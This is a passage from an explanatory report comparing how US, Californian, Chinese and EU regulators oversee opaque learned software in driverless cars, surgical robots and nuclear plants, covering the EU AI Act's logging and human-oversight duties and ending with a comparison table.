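No American federal agency approves a driverless car before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard specifies how well the software must drive. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and it learns of many problems through the crash reports companies must file. If a vehicle repeatedly passes stopped school buses, that is enough evidence of a defect, and NHTSA does not need to find the cause inside the network.

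States license human drivers, and some also license driverless cars. In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer the cars for public use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit quickly, as it did with Cruise. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

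Rules that the department first proposed in 2025 set a minimum of 50,000 test miles for an ordinary car at each stage. If a car covered that distance without a crash, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS study. This much testing can expose a very bad system, but it cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver, so the rest of the application has to provide that evidence.

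In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves vehicle models, and cities control where robotaxis may run. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two models that let the driver stop watching the road in certain conditions. One could use the function at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h, on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing. Since January 2026 a national standard has required new models to carry recorders for automated driving.

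The ministry must also approve software updates that affect this kind of automated driving. An American company can send a new network to its whole fleet without asking NHTSA first. China's rule addresses the problem that test results apply only to the version of the software tested, but it can also delay repairs. If a company finds that its cars miss pedestrians in dark coats, the faulty version stays on the road while the company waits for approval. A regulator can reduce this risk by approving urgent repairs quickly or by restricting the car until the repair is ready.

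### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies across industries, and it is the law that comes closest to regulating opacity itself. It imposes several duties on "high-risk" systems:

- **Transparency.** Users must be able to interpret the system's output well enough to use it properly, and must receive instructions that describe its accuracy and foreseeable risks.
- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events throughout its life. Makers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.
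- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

None of these duties requires an interpretable model. A gallbladder robot could meet the transparency duty by labelling the tubes on a screen and reporting accurate error rates in its manual. The logging duty would have helped in a case like TruDi, but keeping logs for six months may not be enough, since one of the patients who sued was still seeking evidence two and a half years after her operation. The oversight duty does not give a surgeon more time to react, so designers would still need to include stopping points and monitors.

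Governments appoint organisations called notified bodies to review medical devices before sale. If every other reasonable way of verifying a system has failed, the Act lets these bodies demand access to the trained model and its parameters. This access removes secrecy as a cause of opacity but does little about scale and complexity. The reviewer could still use it to run tests that the company had not chosen.

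The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but this right mostly does not cover people harmed by safety-critical machines. It applies to a list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not to critical infrastructure or to medical devices that are high-risk because of product safety law. The disclosure rules in the new liability directive would be more useful to an injured patient.

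Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to driverless cars either, but the EU must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way. A learned safety component in a nuclear power station would probably count as high-risk because the Act's list includes the supply of electricity.

These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. A robot model already on sale by then need not comply until its design changes significantly. A company could therefore sell an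 opaque surgical robot in Europe in early 2028 under medical device law alone, without meeting the Act's duties on logging or oversight.

### Why the requirements differ

The size of the worst possible accident explains much of the difference in what regulators require in each setting. A reactor accident can force a whole region to evacuate, so regulators demand strong evidence of safety before any failure has occurred. By the same reasoning, weaker evidence can be enough for a system on the same site when less is at stake, as with Anderson and Dennis's robot boat.

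Regulators can also require readable software more easily at a controlled site, because engineers can write down what a refuelling machine must do, but not how to recognise every pedestrian. A nuclear regulator could therefore reject every opaque component and lose very little, while the same policy for cars would rule out driverless vehicles.

The number of operators affects what a regulator can examine. ONR can send specialists to each of a few dozen licensed sites. The FDA could not do the same for every hospital that buys a robot, so it reviews the product once and depends on reports afterwards. A regulator can also allow a machine to operate with more uncertainty if it can halt before doing harm. Cars can often do this, but a surgical robot cannot safely stop in the middle of work on an artery.

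History explains the light American federal rules for cars better than these factors do. Federal regulators have always dealt with the vehicle and states with the driver, but a driverless car's software is part of the vehicle and also does the driving. These factors would favour stricter rules, because pedestrians never agreed to the risk and one faulty update can reach thousands of vehicles.

| | Surgical robots | Nuclear plants | Driverless cars |
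|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely accident | Death of one patient, though a shared fault can injure many | Release of radiation over a wide area | Several deaths in a crash, though a shared fault can cause many crashes |
| Control of the site | Controlled room, but anatomy varies | Very high | Low on public roads |
| Number of operators | Thousands of hospitals | Few, each with a licence | Few robotaxi companies, but potentially millions of private owners |
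| Safe stop | Depends on the stage of the operation | Shutting down the reactor is usually safe if cooling continues, but a refuelling machine may not be able to stop safely | Often possible, but risky on a motorway |
| Must the regulator be able to follow the software? | No, if tests and trials are good enough | In effect yes for the most important functions, less so for minor ones | No, though type approval requires an argument the authority can follow |
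| Main reliance | Review of the product before sale | Detailed review before use and continuing control of the site | Approval before sale in Europe and China, action after problems under US federal law |
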